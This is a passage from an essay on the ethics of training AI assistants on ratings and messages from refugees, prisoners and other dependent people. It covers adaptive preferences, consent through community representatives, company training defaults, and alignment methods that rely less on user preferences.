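- **How she came to prefer it.** This is Enoch's answer. A preference isn't fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who holds it shaped it in the right sort of way.

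The last phrase excludes coincidences. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano and the man grows to love playing, that love is still his own. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. A person can make a preference their own by later endorsing it, perhaps after understanding where it came from.

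Enoch argues that we usually have a reason to leave people's choices alone because the choices are theirs, but that this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when a choice rests on a preference caused by injustice. He admits that this conclusion is dangerous. Consent based on such a preference may also lack its full force, so adaptive preferences can affect both a rating's accuracy and the permission to use it. But none of this applies to a person who picks the best of several bad options. Taking that option away would disrespect her on top of the harm she already faces.

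If injustice taught refugees to prefer an assistant that never mentions complaints, an AI developer can't defend the assistant by saying that they prefer it. Enoch's argument doesn't show what they would have preferred without that injustice, so it doesn't give the developer a substitute for their ratings.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, doubts that the criterion is right. Suppose a gay man in a violently homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat the police and street gangs by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and over time he comes to value working together for its own sake. This preference is adaptive and was produced by injustice, but it would be strange to say it isn't fully his own.

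Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's argument is circular. A society might raise women to want, to a moderate degree, to care for others and men to want, to a similar degree, to look after themselves, then give everyone a role that suits them. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is unjust. The objection is serious in subtle cases like this, but it has less force in a refugee camp, because armies that drive families from their homes wrong them whatever the families later prefer.

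In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew instead asks how much room the pressure left a person to make up her own mind. Someone who becomes selfless because her family punished her for wanting things had very little. Someone who has only ever heard that a life without work is worthless has room, but lacks the ideas she would need to disagree. Holt, by contrast, never wanted a child and has one only because of unjust social pressure. Raising the child makes Holt pay attention to what parenthood is like, and Holt comes to value it. Pettigrew thinks Holt can validly consent to a second child.

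This test sorts Mariam's possible preferences rather well. If she stopped wanting to complain because people who complained got into trouble, her preference for the soothing answer should count for little. It should also count for less if nobody ever told her that a refugee can challenge a ration decision. But if she disliked the assistant at first, had to use it because the help desk closed, and found after six months that it was quicker and less humiliating than queuing, her liking for it may be entirely her own, even though the agency treated her badly by closing the desk. Outsiders would often struggle to tell whether she likes the assistant or is resigning herself to something she can't change, which Holt might also be doing.

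### Is it paternalistic to discount what people say?

A refugee might find this insulting. The agency asked what she wanted, she answered, and now a philosopher or an engineer says she only thinks she wants it.

Enoch replies that the situation is at fault, not her. She can be a responsible agent even if injustice shaped her preference, and that influence doesn't by itself justify overruling her. He also urges modesty, since outsiders can rarely tell an adaptive preference from a shrewd choice among bad options.

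Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work, gives more weight to that last difficulty. She argues that women whom outsiders describe as having adaptive preferences are often bargaining, giving up one thing to protect another, and that calling them less than autonomous makes it easier to ignore them. She thinks development workers should question such preferences together with the people who hold them. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding add that people at the bottom of a social order can come to understand it better than those at the top, because they have to deal with parts of it that the powerful never see. Pettigrew's activist, who learned something worth knowing from oppression, is a good example.

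These replies are convincing when the disagreement is about what works in the camp. Suppose Mariam marks down the answer about complaints because the man who collects the forms is a cousin of the official who cut her ration. An expert abroad might wrongly attribute her rating to an adaptive preference. The replies are also convincing when whoever discounts the ratings has something to gain, because an agency that can dismiss inconvenient ratings as the product of hardship will be tempted to do it often.

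Correcting ratings for the effects of fear isn't paternalistic. A developer who corrects for Mariam's wish to please the agency is trying to find out her judgement, not override it. It also isn't paternalistic to tell her that she has a right to appeal and then ask her again.

A developer can also take dependent people seriously while giving their criticism more weight than their praise. Suppose a developer can't tell whether Mariam values answer A 0.5 more than B or 0.5 less. Without fear, either choice would favour one possibility over the other by a ratio of about 1.6. If fear adds 1.0 to A, her choosing A favours the view that she prefers it by a ratio of only 1.3, because she would probably have chosen it even if she preferred B. Her choosing B favours the view that she prefers B by a ratio of 2.1, because she had to overcome her fear to choose it. Complaints from people who depend on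 an agency are therefore better evidence than their compliments. Adaptation probably adds to this difference, since it teaches people to accept what they get.

The charge of paternalism is weakest when the developer is deciding what to teach a model. Paternalism means overruling someone for her own good. If Mariam wants short, soothing answers, the assistant can give them to her. But training on her choice would also influence what other people see, including someone whose complaint would have succeeded. The developer can decline to make her preference the standard for everyone without overruling her about her own life.

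Excluding a dependent person's ratings reduces her influence on the model, which is a real drawback. If a company discards ratings from refugee camps because they might be distorted, its model will learn what makes a good answer about rations from people who have never needed such an answer.

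## Can a community or a representative agree on people's behalf?

An agency that can't rely on Mariam's consent might ask someone else to agree on her behalf. Suppose it takes the training proposal to a camp committee that includes a former lawyer. The committee spends two afternoons on the vendor's contract, gets a ban on selling the messages to anyone else, and signs. Does the agency now have permission to train on Mariam's question about her son's cough?

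The committee's signature would count as Mariam's consent if she had given the committee the power to decide this for her, as people do when they appoint an agent or join a union that bargains for them. But if she never authorised the committee, it can no more consent for her than a neighbour can lend out her bicycle, even if the terms are excellent.

The committee can still do things that Mariam can't. She has no bargaining power alone, and she may not know what to look for in a contract. The committee can also object to harms that affect everyone. Suppose 6,000 of the camp's 10,000 people let the vendor train on their messages, and the agency later uses the model to pick out doubtful claims. It will also pick out claims from the 4,000 who refused. None of them could have prevented this by pressing no, but a committee with a veto could have. So there are good reasons to want a group's agreement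 as well as Mariam's, but problems arise when an organisation uses the group's agreement in place of hers.

### Chiefs and camp leaders

Under research guidelines, researchers are now supposed to consult communities, partly to protect people with little power. Nyirenda and colleagues studied structural coercion in Malawi to see how consultation works in practice. One of them spent three months at the sites of three projects: an observational study in urban schools, a malaria prevention trial covering every household in the chosen villages, and a hospital study of tuberculosis patients. The team interviewed people who had joined and people who hadn't, along with leaders, volunteers and research staff.

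The pressure differed by setting. A head teacher in the city promised to support the school study because the education ministry and an ethics committee had already accepted it. Hospital patients mostly wanted better care than the public clinics could give them. In the villages, some chiefs made threats. One chief said that people who didn't comply would infect others through their mosquitoes and shouldn't go to the clinic if they caught malaria. A villager recalled that "the chief used his power, and everyone complied". A community leader described telling people who might miss a meeting, "I will not write down your name for other relief items".

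This is coercion in Wertheimer's sense, because government clinics in Malawi are free to everyone and a chief has no right to close them to people who won't cooperate with a trial. The researchers often didn't know about the threats, but they needed high coverage, got more of it where leaders backed their volunteers, and rarely questioned how the leaders had achieved it. Kiener would probably compare them to the surgeon who overlooked the uncle's threats.

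Nyirenda and colleagues chose the three projects for variety, so readers cannot tell from them how many chiefs make threats. Still, a leader's own account of making one is hard to dismiss. The chief who worried about mosquitoes was also partly right. A household that ignores malaria prevention can endanger its neighbours, so perhaps a village may insist on some precautions. That reason does not apply to a refugee who keeps her messages private, because she exposes nobody to disease by doing so.

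Leaders can also persuade people without threatening them. *Complex realities* describes a Kenyan malaria vaccine trial in which an assistant chief enrolled his own children and told people that the children had suffered no ill effects. This was honest evidence that he thought the vaccine was safe, but a parent who depended on him for other things might have heard it as an instruction.

In 2018 a team from a Bangladeshi university studied women's sexual and reproductive health in ten Rohingya camps while the authorities were still registering refugees. Some people refused at first because they feared the visit would lead to their return to Myanmar. *Challenges and strategies in conducting sexual and reproductive health research* (Ahmed, Aktar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team asked majhis, the leaders of blocks within the camps, to convince them, and people then agreed to take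 part.

Ahmed and colleagues may be right to credit trust, but refugees could have had other reasons to do what a majhi asked. Majhis also settle disputes and look after security, and the researchers got their names from the camp administration. If Mariam's agency announced its AI project through such a leader and nearly everyone agreed, the agency would learn very little about what they thought of the project.

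### Boards that advise researchers

An advisory board is a more formal arrangement. Researchers train a group of local people, show them each proposed study, and ask whether it would be acceptable and what should change. A malaria research unit that treats migrants and refugees on the Thai-Myanmar border set one up in 2009. *Motivations and perceptions of community advisory boards* (Lwin, Cheah and colleagues, 2014) reports that the board had met 30 times and commented on 28 studies.

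In one study, researchers wanted to test a malaria drug that can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited condition, so they planned to have blood donors on standby. The board decided that the likely benefit to local people outweighed the small risk, but argued intensely about whether to pay the donors for their time on standby. A patient who signs a consent form can't set payment policy, but Lwin and colleagues hope that the board will help write a single policy that local researchers could use when they negotiate with foreign sponsors.

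However, the board's members depend on the unit too. It runs free clinics for people who would otherwise have little access to care, and it provides the board's transport and meeting rooms. One farmer said that staff now treat him with more respect and that "otherwise I am just another patient". Members didn't seem greatly troubled by this dependence, but the man who interviewed them worked for the unit.

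Few people in the villages knew the board existed. One member had told nobody about it, and another kept quiet because she wasn't allowed to cross the border. These are sensible precautions, but villagers can't complain to a representative they don't know they have. Members believed they could reject a study, though Lwin and colleagues don't describe a case where they did.

Researchers on that border haven't treated the board's approval as a replacement for consent. For a later study, described in *Culturally responsive research ethics*, they got approval from the board and two university ethics committees, and then written consent from every participant.

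*A roadmap for navigating partner engagement in community-based autopsy studies* describes a South African board with a better claim to represent people, since its 25 members stand for election every three years. The board warned researchers that families might want an autopsy to reveal whether witchcraft had played a part in a relative's death. The researchers then wrote in the consent form that the procedure would detect only medical causes, which made individual consent better informed. But boards can also begin recruiting participants. In *Community Engagement and Collaboration between Researchers and Community Stakeholders*, a traditional leader from the same province says an advisory committee informs residents about a project and adds, "We always remind them to cooperate".

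### What an ethics committee can approve

An ethics committee reads a study plan before the work starts and can demand changes or stop it. Its members should have the expertise and independence that a person in a ration queue lacks, so it can remove dangerous or unfair requests before anyone has to answer them. Its approval allows researchers to ask for Mariam's consent but doesn't replace it.

Approval by an ethics committee is also a limited safeguard. *Infectious disease research in forcibly displaced populations* (Gross, Tarnas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from refugee camps and informal settlements in poorer countries. An ethics committee had approved 33 of them, but none mentioned involving the community in the original idea or design. In 26, the researchers gave no specific reason for studying displaced people, though the Belmont commission wanted researchers to have one.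 Five required participants to stay in the camp until the study ended. In two handwashing trials in Pakistan, community leaders gave the informed consent.

Gross and colleagues counted only what researchers explicitly reported, and some of the studies date from the 1990s, when journals expected less detail. Even so, communities supplied labour far more often than they helped decide what to study. Local people were involved in 18 of the studies while the work was under way, mostly as health workers.

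Committees can also get in the way of the people they mean to protect. *Environmental health and justice and the right to research* describes a community-based project in Alaska to measure chemicals in breast milk. The ethics board turned down three applications over five years, during which a federal grant expired. When the group consulted lawyers and applied again, the ethics board told it to form an advisory board in each community and barred the research team from sitting on them. Keeping researchers off the advisory boards was a reasonable way to protect their independence, but the requirement came very late for people who had wanted the study from the start.

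### Trusts, commons and Indigenous data

Leaders and committees usually respond to someone else's plan. Shared ownership would let a group set the terms before anyone proposes a use. In a data trust, trustees hold rights over people's data and have a legal duty to use those rights for those people's benefit. In a data commons, contributors pool data under agreed rules about who may use it and who decides.

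In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (July 2026), Vinck and Pham argued for humanitarian digital commons, which would put AI tools and the systems they run on under shared rules of this kind. They point out that aid workers already use AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries, 93% had used AI tools, but only 22% said their organisation had a formal policy. (People who answer surveys about AI probably use it more than their colleagues.) Vinck and Pham think that telling overworked staff to avoid useful tools, without offering a safe alternative, just shifts the responsibility onto them. Staff will use whatever is cheapest and easiest to get, usually a commercial product on terms that few organisations read. Vinck and Pham therefore want aid organisations to build their own shared systems and settle who contributes, who benefits and who can challenge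 a decision.

Vinck and Pham are particularly worried about what they call "intelligence extraction". An agency can protect every refugee's name and still turn refugees' experiences into a model without giving them a say in what it highlights or leaves out. Under their proposal, affected people could refuse certain uses, some uses would need consent or collective governance, and others would be banned. Vinck and Pham founded KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that tens of thousands of organisations use and that is now adding AI features. They know the practical problems well but also have an interest in the sector building on platforms like theirs.

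Calling a dataset a commons doesn't settle who can refuse. If aid agencies are the only members, Mariam is no better off. Open Data Policy Lab's *Building The Future Of Public Interest Ai* (2025) announces a $100,000 award for the Malawi Voice Data Commons, which will let rural Malawians report emergencies in their own languages and will turn the reports into datasets for AI. This could save lives, because people who speak minority languages may struggle to get help in a flood. The announcement promises clear rules in general terms, but it doesn't say whether callers can keep their recordings out of the dataset. Someone reporting a flood is no more able to study the terms than someone texting a crisis line.

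Māori organisations in New Zealand have gone further. Te Hiku Media, a charity that tribes in the far north set up more than 30 years ago, used its archive of Māori recordings to build speech tools. Technology companies then tried to buy the rights. Te Hiku turned them down, according to Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Anyone who wants to connect to its speech software must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance or for mining Māori data (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

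Te Hiku could refuse because it held something the companies wanted and didn't depend on them for anything essential. It also had strong institutions behind it. Kukutai describes Māori tribes as a considerable political and economic force, partly because of settlements under the Treaty of Waitangi, and a charitable trust runs data projects for their national forum. Few refugee communities have anything similar, though many groups elsewhere are interested. The GovLab (2026) received 180 applications from Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries for a programme that helps build data commons.

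Even a strong collective controls only the data it holds. Te Hiku's chief executive told Context it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation roll out a speech model. New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, and Kukutai concludes that the best defence against misuse may be Māori communities. In Mariam's case, the agency already has the messages, so a trust could protect her only if the agency gave up control of them.

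Some Māori thinkers would object to the focus on Mariam's own permission. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea and says that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. This argument is persuasive for genealogy, because one cousin's record also describes another's ancestors, but much less so for a mother's question to an aid agency. Te Hiku also doesn't rely on collective authority alone, since its models use only material that people contributed with full consent and still own.

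If Mariam's agency created a trust and automatically enrolled everyone on the food register, the trustees would have no more permission from her than the agency had, though they might negotiate much better terms than she could.

### What would she have said?

When a doctor treats an unconscious woman because she would presumably agree if she could, the doctor is relying on hypothetical consent. This reasoning can be stretched to cover people who could be asked. In *Community-engagement in research in humanitarian settings*, Bain, Nkfusai and colleagues (2023) report the argument that health workers may override disaster victims' autonomy because shock has temporarily impaired their judgement and asking for consent may waste precious time.

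That argument has some force when a delay could kill the patient and the treatment is for her own good. Model training is different because Mariam can answer, the vendor can wait, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The agency would like to know what she would say if she were free to refuse, and the best way to find out is to make refusing safe and then ask her.

Suppose the agency learns that 60% of the camp would agree under those conditions. Its claim that "people here would agree" would be true of 6,000 people and false of 4,000, and it wouldn't know who was in which group. If it argued that any reasonable person would agree, since the risk is small and the assistant would improve, it would be relying on those reasons and not on anyone's agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to hypothetical contracts on these grounds, saying that they are no contracts at all,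 though the reasons for signing one may still be good. If the agency has good reasons, it should defend them openly as its own, as it would have to do under legitimate interest, and not attribute them to Mariam.

These estimates can still help an agency decide what to rule out. If it expects that most people would refuse once they could do so safely, it shouldn't ask them while they are afraid.

Language models make it easy to generate hypothetical consent. An agency could describe a thousand imaginary refugees to a model, varying their ages, families and histories, ask how each would respond to the training proposal, and have results within hours. Vinck and Pham call this a substitution, because it gives institutions something that costs less than listening to people. They accept a more modest use, in which designers use simulated people to come up with hypotheses and then test them with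 real people.

A simulated refugee's answers may be wrong, because people in camps have written little of the text that models learn from. Better models might reduce that problem, but Vinck and Pham's main objection would remain, which is that people are entitled to be heard and to reject the way others represent them. At a real meeting, someone may stand up and ask why the agency has money for AI when it has just cut the rice ration, and the others may refuse to discuss anything else. If a simulated refugee produced the same question, the agency could end the session.

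People sometimes act on a confident guess about what a friend would want, and do nothing wrong. I might take milk from a friend's fridge without asking, which is fine partly because my friend can tell me to stop and I can replace the milk. But Mariam may never learn that the vendor trained on her messages, and the vendor may be unable to undo the training.

### Women, minorities and prisoners

Leaders often don't know what the women they speak for would say. In the Rohingya study, many women wanted to talk about their health but felt uncomfortable doing so when male relatives were home, so the team's male researchers began chatting with the men outside. If a woman can't speak freely in front of her husband, a majhi's approval is unlikely to reflect her view. His refusal may not reflect it either, because majhis who disliked the study withheld information and discouraged people from taking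 part, perhaps including women who wanted to.

The board on the Thai-Myanmar border had nine men and three women in 2012, although the research unit specialises in malaria in children and pregnant women. One man said, "I try to imagine my pregnant relatives and speak on their behalf". He was taking the job seriously, but having more women on the board would have been a simpler way to represent pregnant women. All twelve members were Karen or Kachin, but the clinics also served Burmans.

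Choosing different representatives can help. *A community engagement approach for an integrated early childhood development intervention* describes researchers in a Kenyan settlement who had planned to find refugee families through refugee leaders. After consulting health officials, they worked with women refugee representatives, who often lived among the mothers of young children and knew them well.

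Elections don't solve the problem for minorities. If 500 of the camp's 10,000 people speak a language that would identify them in a dataset, a proposal could win 95% of the vote even if all 500 voted against it. The people most exposed to a particular harm therefore need their own veto over proposals that risk causing it.

In some places nobody can claim to represent everyone. A camp may hold people from both sides of a war, or people who arrived last week. In Guatemala, researchers on a plastic-burning trial invited 12 to 15 people to form an advisory board but failed to establish it. *A village-level cluster randomized controlled implementation trial* reports that one invited member wanted a truck for their organisation, and that government staff and Indigenous leaders distrusted each other. The Xinca leaders worked as a collective and didn't want one person to speak for the community.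 The researchers gave up on the board and, after consulting local leaders, tried another approach, which was better than appointing whoever was willing to attend.

Prisoners face a harder obstacle, because the prison may forbid them to organise. In *Jones v. North Carolina Prisoners' Labor Union* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state ban union meetings and recruitment among prisoners. A prison that does this can't claim that a few prisoners it picked speak for the rest. The prisoner whom US rules place on an ethics board reviews studies but doesn't consent for anyone. Families, former prisoners and groups such as Worth Rises can speak more freely and are well placed to object to a phone company's plans, but prisoners haven't authorised them to agree on their behalf.

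### When should a representative's agreement count?

Refusing on people's behalf should take less authority than agreeing. If a former prisoner with no formal mandate points out that a voice model will misidentify people, the company should deal with the objection whoever makes it, but if the same person says that prisoners are happy to take part, the company should ask how they know. A mistaken refusal can also do harm, as it did to the mothers in Alaska. So when a representative with a weak mandate objects, the organisation should pause and find a safe way to ask the people affected, instead of dropping the idea for good.

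Agreement also requires that the people affected know who their representatives are and choose them, by secret ballot if they fear one another. They should be able to remove their representatives too, which the three-year terms in South Africa make possible. The party asking for data shouldn't control the representatives' food, travel papers or medical care. In a camp, such control may be impossible to avoid altogether, but a different organisation could at least pay for the committee and its legal advice.

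The committee must also be able to say no, and the best evidence that it can is a past refusal that the other side accepted. Te Hiku can point to one. Committees shouldn't have to meet a quota of refusals, since a new committee has no record yet and one that sees only good proposals may never need to refuse. But if a committee has approved thirty projects in a row without changing any of them, outsiders should question whether the other side would accept a refusal.

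Suppose Mariam's committee meets all these conditions and agrees to the training. The agency may then put its proposal to the camp on the terms the committee negotiated. It must still ask Mariam whether it can use her messages, and leave them out if she says no.

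## What should methods that learn from user preferences do instead?

Most big chatbot companies train on users' conversations unless the user finds the setting and turns it off, so the button above Mariam's chat gave her more say than an ordinary ChatGPT user gets.

### Who trains on chats by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies don't mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot. Anthropic was the last to change. Until autumn 2025 it trained only on the chats of people who had switched training on, and now people have to switch it off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for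 personal data usage*, written for a project that tracks companies' terms.

The practice has spread since. Google announced in July 2026 that it would also train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

How a person refuses depends on the company. The steps below come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Microsoft's Copilot privacy page, and the Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

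| Company | How a consumer refuses | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opts out in the settings or on a privacy page | Covers new conversations only |
| Google | Turns off "Keep Activity" | Google then keeps new chats for only 72 hours, and sending feedback still hands over recent chats |
| Anthropic | Turns off the model improvement setting | Old chats stay in finished models and in training that has already started |
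| Microsoft | Opts out in Copilot's settings | The change can take 30 days |
| Meta | In the EU, objects through a form | King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out in the policies they read |

Few people change a default when they can't see what it does. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes turning it off seem a little selfish.

Organisations get better terms than consumers. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products, or from other organisations' software that runs on its models, unless the organisation opts in. Microsoft doesn't train on data from anyone who signs in to Copilot with an organisational account. Anthropic also keeps chats in its commercial products out of training by default, according to *How do you use personal data in model training?* King and colleagues object to this two-tiered system, in which businesses get by default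 the privacy that consumers have to seek out.

Mariam's assistant would normally fall on the business side. If it ran on one of these services, the vendor wouldn't train on her messages unless the agency agreed to it. That default is better than the one consumers get, but the agency decides whether to change it. Anthropic refers people who use a business customer's service to that customer's own policies. If the agency opts in, Mariam can refuse only if the agency gives her a way to, and the same is true of an employee using a company chatbot. Prisoners have even less protection when the phone company trains its own models, as Securus did, because no outside vendor's default applies.

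Feedback is also one way Mariam's words can enter training without anyone at the agency deciding that they should. Anthropic may train on what people send through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, even in its commercial products. When a consumer who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback to Google, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats as context and may keep what its reviewers read for three years. If an aid assistant worked like this, a thumbs-down on an answer about rice could also send the previous night's question about a child's cough.

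Data can also leak through staff. A caseworker in a hurry may paste Mariam's message into a personal ChatGPT account to translate it. Consumer defaults then apply, and Mariam can't object because she has no account of her own. This is probably common, since Vinck and Pham cite a survey in which nearly all the aid workers had used AI tools and few said their organisation had a formal policy.

### Knowing about it and being stuck anyway

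Better notices wouldn't fix this by themselves. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. They describe the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw from AI training if given the information and the chance. "Sabrina" volunteers as a moderator on a platform that supplies AI training data. She understands exactly what happens to her work, but feels she must either put up with it or leave a community she cares about.

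"Falen", a mental health expert who agreed to label therapy sessions for an AI company, can get a different session if one is too distressing, without losing the rest of her work. This is a much better arrangement than the one "Fiona" had. Fiona agreed to moderate content after interviewers told her that the job might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch videos of the war in her home country, and could not refuse them without losing the job.

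Ajmani and colleagues recruited through research groups, advocacy lists and moderators' forums, so their interviewees know more about AI than most people and may dislike its practices more. If anything, this makes Sabrina's case more telling, because someone who knows less would be no better able to refuse, and Sabrina can at least leave her platform.

### Making refusal cheap

First, an organisation can give people who refuse exactly the same service. Microsoft lets people opt out of training and still have Copilot remember details from their conversations. This works because remembering and training are separate operations. An assistant can record that Mariam has two children and look it up when she asks about her ration, without any change to the model's parameters.

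Google's setting ties chat history to training more closely. Someone who turns off Keep Activity to avoid training also loses the saved record of their chats after three days. For most people that is a nuisance. A refugee who wants to show a caseworker what the assistant told her last week about appealing a decision would have a good reason to leave the setting on, so her data would go into training.

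An agency that lets people use its service without agreeing to training on their data loses almost nothing except the consent of those who would have agreed only to keep the service. But this won't reassure people who doubt that the two are really separate, and people who want to avoid the assistant altogether still need the help desk to stay open.

A second measure is to leave dependent people's data out unless they ask to include it. King and colleagues want policymakers to require this for everyone because, they argue, most people keep the default setting. The case is stronger for people who fear losing food, since opting out can feel like complaining.

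A consumer company would find it hard to exclude only dependent people's data, because it doesn't know who they are. Someone asking ChatGPT about an eviction notice may have nobody else to ask, or may be a law student, and the company would have to pry to find out. Excluding a whole service is much easier. Everyone who uses a ration assistant or a prison tablet depends on the organisation behind it, so the developer can leave out all the data from that service without asking users about their circumstances. Microsoft already excludes people by type of account and by country. These exclusions would still miss the person who relies on a free chatbot because the nearest clinic is a day away. Only a rule that covers all consumers would protect them.

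The exclusion also has to cover ratings and reported chats. Otherwise, people who opted out in the settings will still share their chats when they give a thumbs-down.

Third, organisations should act on objections before they train, because they can do little afterwards. Anthropic says that switching training off won't remove someone's chats from models it has already trained. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete their algorithms as well as the personal data behind them. But nobody will delete a large model because one refugee withdraws her consent.

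An agency could instead hold new messages for three months, announce the date of the training run in the camp, and remove the messages of anyone who objects. The data would be a little out of date, but that hardly matters if the aim is to learn how people phrase their questions. A waiting period can't replace asking, though, because someone who has lost her phone or moved to another camp won't see the announcement, and her failure to object wouldn't show that she consents.

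### Asking people who can say no

The Belmont commission warned researchers against choosing people because they are easy to reach. People who depend on aid are easy to reach, so developers should first seek ratings from others. They could pay refugees who have settled in another country, people in nearby towns who speak the same language, and former aid workers.

These raters can judge whether a translation sounds natural, whether an answer is rude and whether a tired person could follow it. They probably can't say which queue is moving or whether anyone reads the complaint forms. Finding them also costs money, and because they have resettled, they may be better educated than people still in the camp or remember rules that have since changed. So it makes sense to use them for every question they can answer and keep a short list of the ones they can't.

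For that short list, an independent body could collect the ratings. It would need its own staff and phone number, and it shouldn't record ration card numbers. The agency would see results only for groups large enough to hide individuals. The body could be small, because a small independent sample can show whether fear is distorting the ratings in the agency's app.

Using independent collectors has drawbacks. A second organisation would hold information about refugees and could lose it. If the agency pays the collectors, they also have reason to please it, so a donor should pay them instead. Some people may doubt that the collectors are independent and keep giving polite answers.

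Whoever collects the ratings should pay the people who give them, preferably by the hour and even if they stop halfway, so that nobody continues a task they dislike just for the money. The payment also has to stay out of the agency's records, because an agency that sets rations by income might cut the food of anyone who earned money by rating its chatbot.

Sharing benefits with the whole camp makes more sense for messages, because Mariam has already written hers. The vendor could give the agency free use of the assistant, or publish its improvements for a neglected language so that others can build on them. People who refuse would benefit too, so they would lose little by refusing. But the agency would then gain from a high rate of agreement, and may start to encourage people to agree.

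### Keeping the training close to home

An aid agency can get much of what it wants from training without training the model. If forty people in a week ask about a distribution point that has closed, staff can correct the page where the assistant looks up its answers, which fixes its replies by the next day. A training run would take weeks, and the model might still give the old address.

If the agency does need to train something, it can limit the training to a model that serves the people whose data it uses. Developers can leave the vendor's general model unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters that only the agency's assistant uses. This keeps Mariam's messages out of products for other customers. It also makes mistakes easier to undo, because the agency can delete the extra parameters and train new ones without her messages. King and colleagues mention a related design from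 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, that lets data owners decide when their data is active in a model.

The agency would have to pay for and maintain the add-on, which would learn less than a large model trained on everything. Staff could still use a local model to sort claims, so the contract should forbid that too.

### Learning less from clicks

All of this assumes that developers will keep treating people's choices as the standard for a good answer. Several researchers think developers should rely less on those choices.

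Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, start from the way AI researchers usually model a choice. The model treats people as roughly rational and gives the probability of choosing an option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is how much value the person expects from c, and β is how reliably she picks what she values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always picking the best option. With two answers and β = 1, this is the formula that developers would fit to Mariam's choices. A low β can describe a careless rater, but not one whom fear always pushes in the same direction. Developers can try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions, the choices fit equally well with the absurd theory that the person always tries to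 get what she wants least.

One proposal is to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Learning from ratings would still be fine for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on a single scale.

This suits an aid assistant well. A human caseworker who never told people that they could appeal would be bad at her job, even if her clients thanked her warmly. The agency could require the assistant to mention the appeal procedure whenever it explains a cut in someone's ration. In training, developers would throw out every answer that breaks this rule and use ratings only to choose among the rest. Mariam's clicks could then make the answers shorter or kinder but couldn't remove the part about appeals.

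The developers would still need to hear from refugees like her about what the role involves. Agencies write caseworkers' job descriptions, and an agency might well include a duty to report suspicious claims. Refugees might answer that an assistant they have to confide in should never make such reports. If they are afraid to say this in a meeting, the negotiation will go wrong for the same reason the ratings did.

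Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process and that one could justify to the people affected, even when those people disagree about values. A claim doesn't depend on how strongly a person feels or how often they click. Mariam has a claim to know why her ration shrank, even if years of hardship have taught her not to ask. Donors have a claim to have the food protected from theft, and a fair principle has to take both claims into account.

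Claims are more robust than preferences here, although outsiders won't think of all of them. They would probably list food and privacy, but they might not realise that a woman shares her phone with a brother-in-law, so a reminder about a clinic appointment could put her in danger. Somebody has to be able to raise that claim safely and to reject a principle that ignores it.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to treating preferences as fixed. They review evidence that people form preferences partly by using tools and by answering questions about what they want. Hunger changes how impatient people are, and scarcity makes them favour immediate relief. Mariam may therefore give a different rating the day before a distribution than the day after, and a careful researcher would wait until people had eaten before collecting ratings.

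Kanwal and Tran want developers to track how a system changes people's preferences over time and to limit that influence. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on accurate beliefs and not come from manipulation. Suppose that after six months, people who use the assistant appeal far less often than people who use the help desk. The assistant may be correcting mistakes before anyone needs to appeal, but if the mistakes remain, it may be teaching people to put up with them.

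That is useful as a warning but more worrying as a goal for an aid agency, because an organisation that controls people's food would also be managing what they come to want. The agency would also have to follow the same people for months, collecting more data from those least able to refuse. Only those people can say whether they endorse the change, preferably when they aren't hungry and the agency isn't listening.

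Role-based standards are the easiest of these ideas to use now. A developer can write a rule about appeals this week and test whether the assistant follows it, whereas fair processes and long-term monitoring would require institutions that most camps don't have.

### What if leaving people out makes the assistant worse?

The best objection to this caution is that it will harm the people it is meant to protect. A model learns from the people in its training data, so if developers leave out refugees, prisoners and patients, it will answer office workers well and Mariam badly. People who already had no say over their rations will also have no influence on how the assistant behaves. Medical researchers made this mistake for a long time by keeping pregnant women out of drug trials for their own safety, so doctors had to treat them with drugs that nobody had tested in pregnancy.

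AI companies make a version of this argument themselves. Microsoft says that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures, and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) gives the same reason for training on varied data. The argument may be true even though the companies have an obvious interest in making it. Microsoft currently excludes users in Nigeria from Copilot's training. This protects their privacy, but if Copilot keeps misunderstanding Hausa speakers there, their conversations won't help improve it.

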